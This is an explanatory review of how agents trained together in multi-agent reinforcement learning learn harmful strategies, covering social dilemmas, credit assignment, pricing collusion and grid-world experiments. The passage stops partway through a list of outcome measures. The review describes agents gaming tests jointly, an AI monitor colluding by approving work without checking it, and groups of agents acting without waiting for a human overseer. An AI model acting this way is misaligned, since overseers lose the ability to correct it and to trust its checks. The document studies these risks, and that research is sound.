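# Harmful strategies learned by agents trained together: evidence, diagnosis and remedies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

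## What it means for agents to be trained together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, where each one's actions affect the others. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which two programs collected apples on a small grid, earning one point per apple. Each program could also fire a beam, and two hits took the other program out of the game for a while. Firing earned no points, but where apples were scarce the programs learned to fire at each other, because each could collect all the apples while its rival was out.

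Nobody designed that outcome, and the scoring rule seems harmless. Similar concerns arise when shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high, or when language models that should work separately learn to share answers. Explaining how such behaviour develops requires some terms, mostly from game theory and single-agent reinforcement learning.

### The Markov game

An agent is a program that observes, acts and receives reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and the rule may involve chance: step forward with probability 0.7, say, and turn left with probability 0.3. The reward is a number that arrives after each step, and the designers of the environment decide what earns it. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

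return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the default in the apple experiment, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return.

For several agents the standard model is the Markov game. In the form that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, give for any number of agents, it has these parts:

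⟨ n, S, A₁ … Aₙ, p, r₁ … rₙ, γ ⟩

There are n agents. S is the set of possible environment states, and Aᵢ is the set of actions available to agent i. The function p gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. The function rᵢ gives agent i's reward, which also depends on the state and all the agents' actions, and γ is the discount factor. In the apple game, n is 2, a state records the positions of both players and all the apples, and each player has eight actions (four steps, two turns, firing and standing still). Agents rarely see the whole state, so most versions add a function that determines what each agent observes, and the policies choose actions based on those observations.

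Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, p and rᵢ both depend on what all the agents do. An agent's return therefore depends on its co-players' policies as much as on its own, so it makes little sense to ask how good a policy is without saying who else is playing. The combination of all the agents' policies, called the joint strategy, determines the outcome.

Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the learning algorithm uses the rewards, but the policy never takes them as input. A trained policy can run with learning switched off, in a place where there is no reward, and it keeps the habits it learned in training.

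### Who gets the reward, and who learns from what

In a team game, all agents have the same reward function (r₁ = r₂ = … = rₙ), so they succeed or fail together. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is exactly another's loss. Most situations of interest are mixed-motive, meaning each agent has its own reward, and the rewards partly align and partly conflict.

Du and colleagues use football to explain the difference between shared rewards and mixed motives. Players who care only about winning have a shared reward, and each can trust the others to pass whenever passing helps. If players are also paid a bonus for each goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because a player may now shoot when a pass would have been better for the team. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, each player gains most by scoring one, even though that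 is the worst thing they could do for the team.

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but a single reward for the whole team does not show whose actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. One result is the "lazy agent", which contributes little but still receives the team's reward.

Training arrangements differ in what each agent learns from. Under independent learning, every agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the scenery. Q-learning is the usual example. Agent i keeps an estimate, Qᵢ(o, a), of the return it can expect if it takes action a after observing o. After each step it nudges the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

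Qᵢ(o, a) ← Qᵢ(o, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(o′, a′) − Qᵢ(o, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the update, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Other agents affect the update only through rᵢ and o′. Because they are learning too, their effect keeps shifting, so to each agent the rules of the world seem to change. Leibo and colleagues trained their apple gatherers this way, with a neural network in place of a table of estimates.

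At the opposite extreme, one central controller chooses every agent's actions. This reduces the problem to a single-agent one, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions. Centralised training with decentralised execution lies in between, and Amato describes it as the most common arrangement. During training, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone. Typically, a "critic", a network that estimates returns, uses all the agents' observations and actions to guide the training of policies that each use only their own agent's observations. Agents trained this way can become closely adapted to one another even if they never exchange a message.

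Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. The agent always has an opponent of about its own strength, and each game provides experience from more than one player's position. The chess and Go program AlphaZero learned this way. The drawback is that everything the agent learns about other players comes from its own play.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory of harmful joint behaviour goes back to a game in which two players each choose once, either to cooperate or to defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

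| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most reward when the other agents' policies are fixed. Defecting earns more than cooperating against both a cooperator (4 rather than 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0), so it is the best response to either.

An equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no single agent gains by changing its own policy. When the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this table. If one player switches to cooperating while the other still defects, the one who switches drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation would give both players 3, but either could then get 4 by defecting. Learners may settle at an equilibrium even when, as here, another outcome would be better for both players.

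What makes a game of this kind a social dilemma is a set of inequalities among the four payoffs. Game theorists write R for the reward of mutual cooperation (here 3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (4) and S for the "sucker's" payoff of cooperating with a defector (0). This S has nothing to do with the set of states. The conditions, in the version that Leibo and colleagues use, are:

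1. R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
3. 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The game of Chicken (payoffs 3,3 / 1,4 / 4,1 / 0,0, reading along the rows) has only greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator but two defectors do worst. The Stag Hunt (4,4 / 0,3 / 3,0 / 1,1) has only fear, because nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, but a player who expects betrayal does better to defect too.

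In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation (a payoff of 4 each) and mutual defection (1 each) are both equilibria. Which one a pair of learners reaches depends not only on the payoffs but also on where the learners start, how they explore and whom they meet.

A game that lasts a thousand steps has no single action called "defect", so Leibo and colleagues apply the inequalities to whole policies. They pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and count policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above another as defecting. They then play policies from the two groups in every pairing and enter the average returns in the four cells of a payoff matrix. If the inequalities hold, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. Because researchers choose the thresholds, a report that agents "learned to defect" depends partly on that choice.

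### Harmful to whom?

"Emergent" here describes behaviour that arose during training without anyone programming or directly rewarding it, like the beam-firing in the apple game. It does not imply that the group has a mind of its own, or that the behaviour is bad.

"Misaligned" describes behaviour that departs from what an agent's principal wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" to mean the person, group or other body on whose behalf the agent acts. Behaviour can be harmful without being misaligned in this sense. For example, if two shops' pricing agents settle on high prices, the shops may be pleased, but their customers pay more.

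We should therefore say who is harmed each time we call a strategy harmful. The victim may be another agent, as in the apple game, where the only loss is a simulated player's apples. It may be the principal, who pays for a team of warehouse robots and gets the work of half of them. Or it may be someone outside the system, like the shops' customers. A remedy for one of these harms can easily leave the others untouched. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that giving every actor an agent that serves it faithfully will not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

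Even for the agents themselves, whether an outcome is worse depends on how it is measured. Du and colleagues mention two possible measures, the sum of all rewards and the reward of the worst-off agent. In the payoff table, one player exploiting the other is better than mutual defection by the first measure (4 + 0 against 1 + 1) but worse by the second (0 against 1). Neither measure counts anyone outside the game, such as customers, so total reward in a simulation can rise while people it does not model are harmed.

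### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and reward hacking

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, based on whether the designers want the agents to cooperate or compete and whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly shared or opposed.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it. One demonstration used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, fine-tuned on different driving rules. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. On the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Each convention works well among drivers who share it, but the two models had learned theirs separately. Agents trained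 together, by contrast, have the chance to settle on one convention, though it may not be a good one.

This scheme defines conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual defection counts as conflict because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they cooperated. But the outcome in which one player exploits the other, taking 4 and leaving 0, does not count, because every alternative would leave the exploiter with less. The definition captures waste well, but it is too narrow for anyone concerned with harm to a particular agent.

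Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and the standard example is firms that keep prices above the competitive level. Definitions from law and economics usually involve secrecy and often a broken rule. Hammond and colleagues note that intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. They add that the usual distinction between explicit collusion (the parties communicate) and tacit collusion (they do not) may not hold for programs whose communication looks nothing like ours. A workable definition that doesn't depend on intent is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of someone the system is meant to serve or protect. This covers the pricing case and also an AI monitor that learns to approve the work of another AI without properly checking it.

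Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion, however, may do more damage as agents become more capable, because in both cases the agents' objectives diverge from the desired outcome.

A fourth type is joint reward hacking, in which a group of agents earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward was meant to measure. Suppose one agent writes software, another writes the tests, and both receive reward whenever the tests pass. The pair can collect full reward with tests that check nothing. They coordinate well and no rival agent loses anything, but the principal ends up with untested software. Hammond and colleagues give this no heading of its own, probably because they set aside risks that arise in much the same way with a single system, as reward hacking can. They come closest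 when they extend collusion to agents whose interests coincide but who are "jointly misaligned". The group version still deserves separate attention because the fault may not show in either agent alone. An agent that writes empty tests does little damage when paired with a careful programmer, and the same is true of a careless programmer paired with a strict tester. If the second agent was there specifically to check the first, the failure is both collusion and reward hacking.

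### The problem of attribution

The same harmful behaviour can come from the reward, the learning algorithm, the environment or the partners an agent trained with. In the apple game, Leibo and colleagues kept the reward at one point per apple, but agents became more aggressive when apples were scarcer (the environment) and when the agents had larger neural networks (the learner). In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained Q-learning agents on the payoff table above. Agents paired at random learned to defect. With the same payoffs and learning rule, agents that could choose a partner after seeing everyone's last move came to cooperate most of the time, after roughly 15,000 episodes. The categories overlap, since a pairing rule could also count as part of the environment. Changing the reward could also matter,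 because a lower payoff for exploiting a cooperator would remove greed as a motive for defecting. A single training run cannot separate these explanations, so experiments have to change one factor while holding the others fixed. Even then, the result may not generalise, because causes interact. The larger networks that made agents more aggressive over apples made them more cooperative in a second game, where two wolves hunt the same prey.

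## Why sensible rewards can produce harmful joint behaviour

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including settings that no experiment has tried, but it leaves other cases open. Proofs about harmful joint behaviour mostly concern tiny games, often with two agents and two actions each, where a few lines of algebra show where learning leads. These games are far simpler than a warehouse or a market, but they can show that a single cause is enough to produce a bad outcome. For example, an unlucky starting point can do so even when the reward is faultless.

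### The learning gradient in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, each choosing independently. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited), agent 1's expected payoff is

V₁ = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q

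An agent that learns by gradient ascent keeps adjusting its policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. Agent 1 controls only p, so its learning depends on how V₁ changes with p:

∂V₁/∂p = −1

The slope is −1 for every q, so raising p by 0.1 lowers agent 1's expected reward by 0.1, however likely agent 2 is to cooperate. Agent 1 therefore learns to reduce p until it reaches zero. The same holds for agent 2, so both end up defecting and receive a reward of 1 each.

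This is a loss because agent 1 gains a great deal from agent 2's cooperation (the term 3q), but agent 2's training does not take that gain into account. The two payoffs add up to 2 + 2p + 2q, so agents trained on the total would both learn to cooperate fully. Each agent's reward correctly measures what that agent receives but omits that agent's effect on the other.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, derive this slope for any game with two players and two actions each. They prove that if both players follow it in very small steps, their average payoffs converge to those of some equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so each player's average payoff must approach 1. The proof assumes that both players know the payoffs and can see each other's probabilities. Real learners estimate the slope from samples, which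 makes their path noisier but doesn't change the average direction of their steps.

Two other assumptions matter more. The policies have no memory of earlier rounds, and neither agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. If either assumption fails, cooperation can persist.

### The stag hunt and risk dominance

In the prisoner's dilemma, one might blame the temptation to exploit a cooperator. The stag hunt has no such temptation. In one version, two agents that both hunt the stag get 4 each, an agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0. (The version given earlier paid only 1 each when both chose hare.) If p and q are now the probabilities of hunting stag, then

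V₁ = 4pq + 3(1 − p), so ∂V₁/∂p = 4q − 3

Hunting stag gives an agent a higher expected reward only if the other agent hunts stag with probability above 0.75. If both agents start at 0.5, the slope of each agent's expected reward with respect to its own probability of hunting stag is −1. With a step size of 0.1, that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.26 and 0.064, and reaches zero on the fourth step. The decline speeds up because the less often one agent hunts stag, the more the other gains by hunting it less often too.

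The reward seems sensible here, since both agents do best when both hunt stag, yet they end up with 3 each instead of 4. Under this learning rule, the pair reaches the better equilibrium only if p + q starts above 1.5, as it does for one eighth of all possible starting pairs. These starting pairs form the equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it.

Game theorists compare the two equilibria with a test from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies to a stag hunt. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies what one player would lose by switching alone by what the other would lose by doing the same. The equilibrium with the larger product is called risk-dominant. Switching away from stag loses each player 4 − 3 = 1, so the product is 1. Switching away from hare loses each player 3 −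 0 = 3, so the product is 9. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, although stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that it pays both players more. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) shows that when a hare has a fixed value, as here, hare is risk-dominant whenever that value is more than half of what each player gets from hunting stag together.

In symmetric games with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* reports a stronger result by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, that only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable. Roughly, if players occasionally make random mistakes, the population will spend almost all its time at that equilibrium in the long run. But *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example with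 more than two players in which the risk-dominant strategy has the smaller basin.

Which starting points lead to each outcome depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) analyses a stag hunt in which hunting the stag is the better choice when the partner does so with probability above two thirds. Under replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary theory by which actions that do better than average become more common, about 26% of starting points lead both players to hunt the stag. The gradient rule above gives about 22% for the same game.

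In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained pairs of independent learners on a stag hunt, varying the payoff for hunting the stag alone and how much each agent valued its partner's payoff. The payoff for hunting alone affected how often the pairs converged on hunting together, although neither agent receives it at either equilibrium. A designer who checks only that the best outcome has the highest reward can therefore miss a payoff that affects which outcome the agents learn.

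### Repeated play, cooperation and cartels

The agents described so far have played many rounds, but their policies ignored earlier rounds. An agent that can see past moves can make its cooperation depend on them. The simplest example is a trigger strategy, in which the agent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma use this strategy, with discount factor γ. An agent that keeps cooperating earns

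3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

If it defects now, it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round:

4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever γ is one third or more. At γ = 0.99, cooperating yields 300 and defecting yields 103, so the one-off gain from defecting is tiny compared with the loss from ending cooperation.

The folk theorem generalises this. If the players care enough about the future, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce can be sustained in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means more than 1 each. As *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) notes, the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. These include both players always defecting and both playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating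 first and then copying the other player's last move.

The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that learners will find it. Memory also does not help in every game. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that it creates no better equilibrium in a stag hunt, where the best outcome is already an equilibrium of a single round.

The same algebra applies to a cartel, where "cooperate" means keeping a high price and "defect" means undercutting. The trigger strategy becomes a threat of a price war, and the same calculation shows when that threat is enough to prevent undercutting. The only difference is that the customers, who pay the high price, aren't players, so the table doesn't include their payoffs. Whether reciprocity between agents is good or bad depends on who is left out of the game, and can't be determined from the strategy alone. Whether Q-learners can find such strategies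 is a separate question, which researchers have studied most closely for pricing.

Trigger strategies depend on three testable conditions. The agents must be able to observe or infer past moves, they must give enough weight to future rewards, and the interaction must have no known last round. If the last round is known, a rational player defects in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

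### Why guarantees for one learner fail

A single Q-learning agent's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The guarantee also requires the environment's transition probabilities and rewards to be fixed, so that the true values don't change.

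With a second agent in the environment, the transition probabilities that agent 1 faces are

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over agent 2's actions a₂

where π₂ is agent 2's policy. The underlying rules p may be fixed, but P₁ changes whenever agent 2 learns something. The same goes for agent 1's expected reward. This is non-stationarity. In the stag hunt above, hunting stag is worth 3.6 against a partner who hunts it 90% of the time, and 2 once the partner has dropped to 50%. An estimate based on old experience can be right about the old partner and wrong about the current one.

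Learning may then never settle. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. When both follow their gradients, their probabilities of showing heads circle around one half indefinitely. Singh and colleagues show that the average payoffs still converge to those of an equilibrium, but their proof covers two players with two actions each, not neural networks in a large Markov game.

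The lack of a guarantee does not prove harm. Du and colleagues cite an argument that non-stationarity can help, because a growing number of co-players can push agents to explore when they would otherwise be stuck on a mediocre policy. Many independent learners also converge. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if they converge to fixed, deterministic policies, they have reached an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one.

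### Why a shared reward blurs credit

Giving all agents the same reward removes the conflict of interest in the prisoner's dilemma, at the price of a weaker learning signal. Suppose N agents share a reward equal to the sum of their contributions, and each contribution varies independently with variance σ². To find out whether one agent's first action is better than its second by some amount δ, we can try each action m times and compare the average team rewards. Independent variances add up, so each trial has variance Nσ², and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

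√(2Nσ²/m)

For δ to be at least twice this error, m must be at least 8Nσ²/δ². If δ equals σ, a lone agent needs 8 trials of each action, and an agent in a team of 1,000 needs 8,000. Rewarding agents with the average contribution instead of the sum does not change these numbers, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

The same problem affects gradient learning. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) approximate the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as the noise from its own exploration plus N − 1 times the noise from each other agent, where N is the number of agents. To keep the error constant, the number of samples per update has to grow with N.

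Part of the difficulty remains even without noise. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider n agents that each have one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0. The learning algorithm sees only the average. That average can take just n + 1 values, so a single trial reveals little about which agents chose correctly. In the worst case, an algorithm needs at least

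(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials to find a nearly optimal policy. This comes to about 46 trials for 1,000 agents and 2,800 for 100,000. If the algorithm can also see each agent's local reward, the number need only grow with the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and the trials explore widely enough.

Other tasks scale far worse. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) describes a simple cooperative task with two actions per agent, in which the chance that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

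Harmful habits can persist under a shared team reward because it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed. If one agent in a large team does something that slightly reduces the team's reward, its learning signal may be too noisy to discourage the behaviour. For the same reason, a lazy agent may not learn to contribute more. Individual rewards are easier to learn from but can bring back the social dilemma, so much work on team rewards looks for ways to credit each agent for its own contribution while keeping the agents' interests aligned.

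### When agents that accept oversight form a group that does not

Loss of human control is a more direct kind of harm. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides. The agent has a reason to wait because it knows that its estimate of the action's value may be wrong, and waiting lets the human block a harmful action.

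Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether the reason survives when there are several agents. They count an agent as individually corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off when all the others are off. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait. The human knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly, and β measures how often. For an agent whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is best when

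−σ²/2β ≤ μ ≤ σ²/2β

A confident agent facing an error-prone human therefore prefers not to ask.

Their main example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. With β = 1 the limit is 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. Together they face these expected payoffs, each calculated from that agent's own beliefs:

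| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Switching off is never a best response, so the table omits it. Agent 1 does better by acting whether agent 2 acts or waits, and if agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too. So both launch their campaigns without asking the manager, although each expects a higher payoff if both wait. Agent 1 launches because, if it waited, the manager might run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

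The assumptions are narrow. There is one overseer, and everyone receives the same actual payoff, although the agents disagree about what it will be. The agents know each other's beliefs, move at the same time and cannot communicate. Their beliefs are fixed and they do not learn, so the result is about group incentives, not the effects of training. In the example, each agent on its own prefers waiting by only about 0.01, so a small change in the numbers could reverse that preference.

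The link between individual and group corrigibility depends on how the agents' effects combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, a group is corrigible exactly when each member is. This is because the other agent's contribution is the same whether an agent acts or waits, so it doesn't affect the comparison. They describe this as a knife-edge case and report failures under several other ways of combining values, though the published plots show failures only for the 40/60 rule. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already shown that suitable beliefs can make agents corrigible in particular multi-agent games. The two results are compatible, because the later paper proves only that failures exist.

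Agents also won't necessarily reach a bad equilibrium just because one exists. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two national cyber-defence systems that get 6 each if both wait for approval and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the group counts as incorrigible. But the gradient for waiting is 3q − 1, where q is the probability that the other system waits, so simple learners that each start with a 0.5 probability of waiting would learn to wait.

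### Telling the causes apart

Two agents may avoid working together because their reward favours defection, or because they started on the side of a threshold from which training leads away from cooperation. Theory helps us tell such causes apart by predicting what should happen when we change one factor and train again.

| Suspected cause | Change this and hold the rest fixed | Prediction if the suspicion is right |
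|---|---|---|
| The reward favours harm | The payoffs, so that harm no longer pays | The harm disappears. Under the old payoffs it persists across learning rules and partners. |
| A shared reward blurs credit | The amount of data per update, or each agent's share of the credit | The fault shrinks. If the reward itself favoured harm, more data would make the harm more reliable. |
| The learning algorithm | The update rule, the starting policies or the memory of past moves | The outcome changes although the payoffs are identical. |
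| The environment | The layout, the supply of resources or what agents can observe | The outcome changes although the reward rule and the learners are the same. |
| The training partners | Who trains with whom | The same kind of agent learns different behaviour with different co-players. |

Researchers have found examples of all four causes. One cause is the reward, and Peysakhovich and Lerer consider agents that also value their partner's payoff. If both agents in the stag hunt above receive the average of their two payoffs, the threshold for hunting stag falls from 0.75 to 0.375, so a pair that starts at 0.5 reaches the better equilibrium.

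In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), players in a prisoner's dilemma could simulate each other before choosing. Pairs that started close to a cooperative policy cooperated at first under either of two learning rules, but the cooperation lasted only under the rule in which each learner took account of how its own policy would change the other's learning.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents in eight versions of a stag hunt on a small grid. Each agent received 25 for hunting together, 2 for foraging, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. In the four versions where the stag moved towards the nearest agent, the pairs learned to hunt together much of the time. In three of the four where it moved at random, they almost always foraged. Yasir and colleagues link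 this to risk dominance, but by the usual test these payoffs favour hunting, which has the higher expected reward once the partner hunts with probability above about 0.12. The random movement must have had an effect that the payoffs don't capture, perhaps by making it harder for both agents to reach the stag at the same moment.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) studied agents that take account of their co-players' learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that whether they learned to cooperate depended on their partners. Agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate in a group that also contained ordinary learners, but kept defecting in a group made up only of learning-aware agents.

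The type of reward may also predict the type of failure. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) expects fully cooperative training to encourage collusion by making agents defer to a group. Rewards for individual contributions could lead to free-riding and false claims of credit, and competitive training could lead to conflict and exploitation. These predictions are partly conjectures from recent incidents, but experiments that change only the reward could test them.

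Even a well-controlled experiment can fail to rule out other causes of a bad outcome. In the stag hunt, different payoffs, a different starting point or a partner committed to hunting stag could each lead a pair to hunt stag when they would otherwise settle for hare. If one of these changes works, the bad outcome depended on that factor in that setting. The other factors aren't ruled out, because the outcome depended on them too.

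## Simulation experiments with agents that pursue their own rewards

Simulations make it easy to change one factor at a time and retrain the agents. Most experiments of this kind use small grid worlds, where each agent receives its own reward and learns independently.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues call their apple game Gathering. In their first experiment, they varied how many steps a collected apple takes to grow back and how many steps an agent stays out of the game after two hits from the beam. Slower regrowth makes apples scarcer, and a longer removal gives the attacker more time with the apples to itself.

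Each agent's Q-learning network was small (two hidden layers of 32 units). Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured aggressiveness as the number of times they fired divided by the time both were in play. Agents fired most where apples were scarce and victims stayed out of play for a long time, and least where apples were plentiful and victims soon returned. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When firing rates changed later, they almost always rose.

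Every run used the same scoring rule, one point per apple, but the environment changed the incentives. A longer delay changed how much an agent gained by removing its rival. A designer who inspected only the scoring rule would miss this.

In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase a third player (the prey). When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, with a bonus if both are there. Leibo and colleagues varied the distance and the bonus, and counted how many wolves were nearby at each capture. Increasing either the distance or the bonus led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating: meeting first and then hunting together, or one wolf finding the prey and waiting for the other.

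### Why larger networks had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues also varied how much weight agents gave to later rewards, and agents that gave them more weight defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is because firing takes time now and brings a benefit only later, when the rival is out of the way. The argument that patience sustains cooperation in repeated games does not apply here, because it requires agents that can respond to what a co-player did earlier, and these agents chose each action from their current view of the grid alone. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

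Each agent learned from a store of its recent experience. Enlarging this store from 100,000 steps to a million reduced defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps an attacker aim, and that it gives wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

Only network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games, with larger networks increasing attacks in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks doing more of whatever was harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it has to line up its beam with a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only has to chase the prey, whereas a pair must also adjust to each other's movements.

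This account fits the results, although the experiment varied only network size and did not separately measure how hard each skill was. If the account is right, whether more capable agents cooperate more depends on whether cooperation or defection takes more skill in the particular game.

### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

To test whether Gathering is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from training runs with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from runs with scarce apples and long removals. They then filled in a payoff matrix for each setting of the two delays by pairing policies from the two groups until the average payoffs stabilized.

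Some settings were not dilemmas, but most of those that were had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Greed gave agents a reason to attack because an attacker did well against a peaceful agent. Fear gave them another, because two attackers tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an attacker gets no such time. Wolfpack produced all three classic games (the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt), depending on the bonus and the capture distance.

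The matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to the same game, a prisoner's dilemma, yet larger networks had opposite effects in the two. The matrix also depends on which policies are sampled. A cooperator that learned where apples were plentiful may play poorly where they are scarce, so its score there may not be the best a peaceful agent could get.

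The labels also need careful interpretation. "Aggressiveness" in Gathering counts shots, including misses, which is not enough to infer hostility. In a later experiment, the same kind of action helped preserve the food supply.

### A shared resource and four measures of the outcome

That experiment is by Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. A common-pool resource is one that many can use and nobody can easily fence off, such as a fishery, where whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. In their commons game, the resource is again apples, but the rate at which an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of it:

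| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | No regrowth until the next episode |

Agents can also fire a beam. One hit removes the victim for 25 steps, and neither side gains or loses any points directly.

Individual scores are a poor guide to what happens to the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. Suppose N agents play for T steps, and Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i. Then, averaging over episodes:

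Efficiency: U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

Equality: E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ)

Sustainability: S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects its rewards

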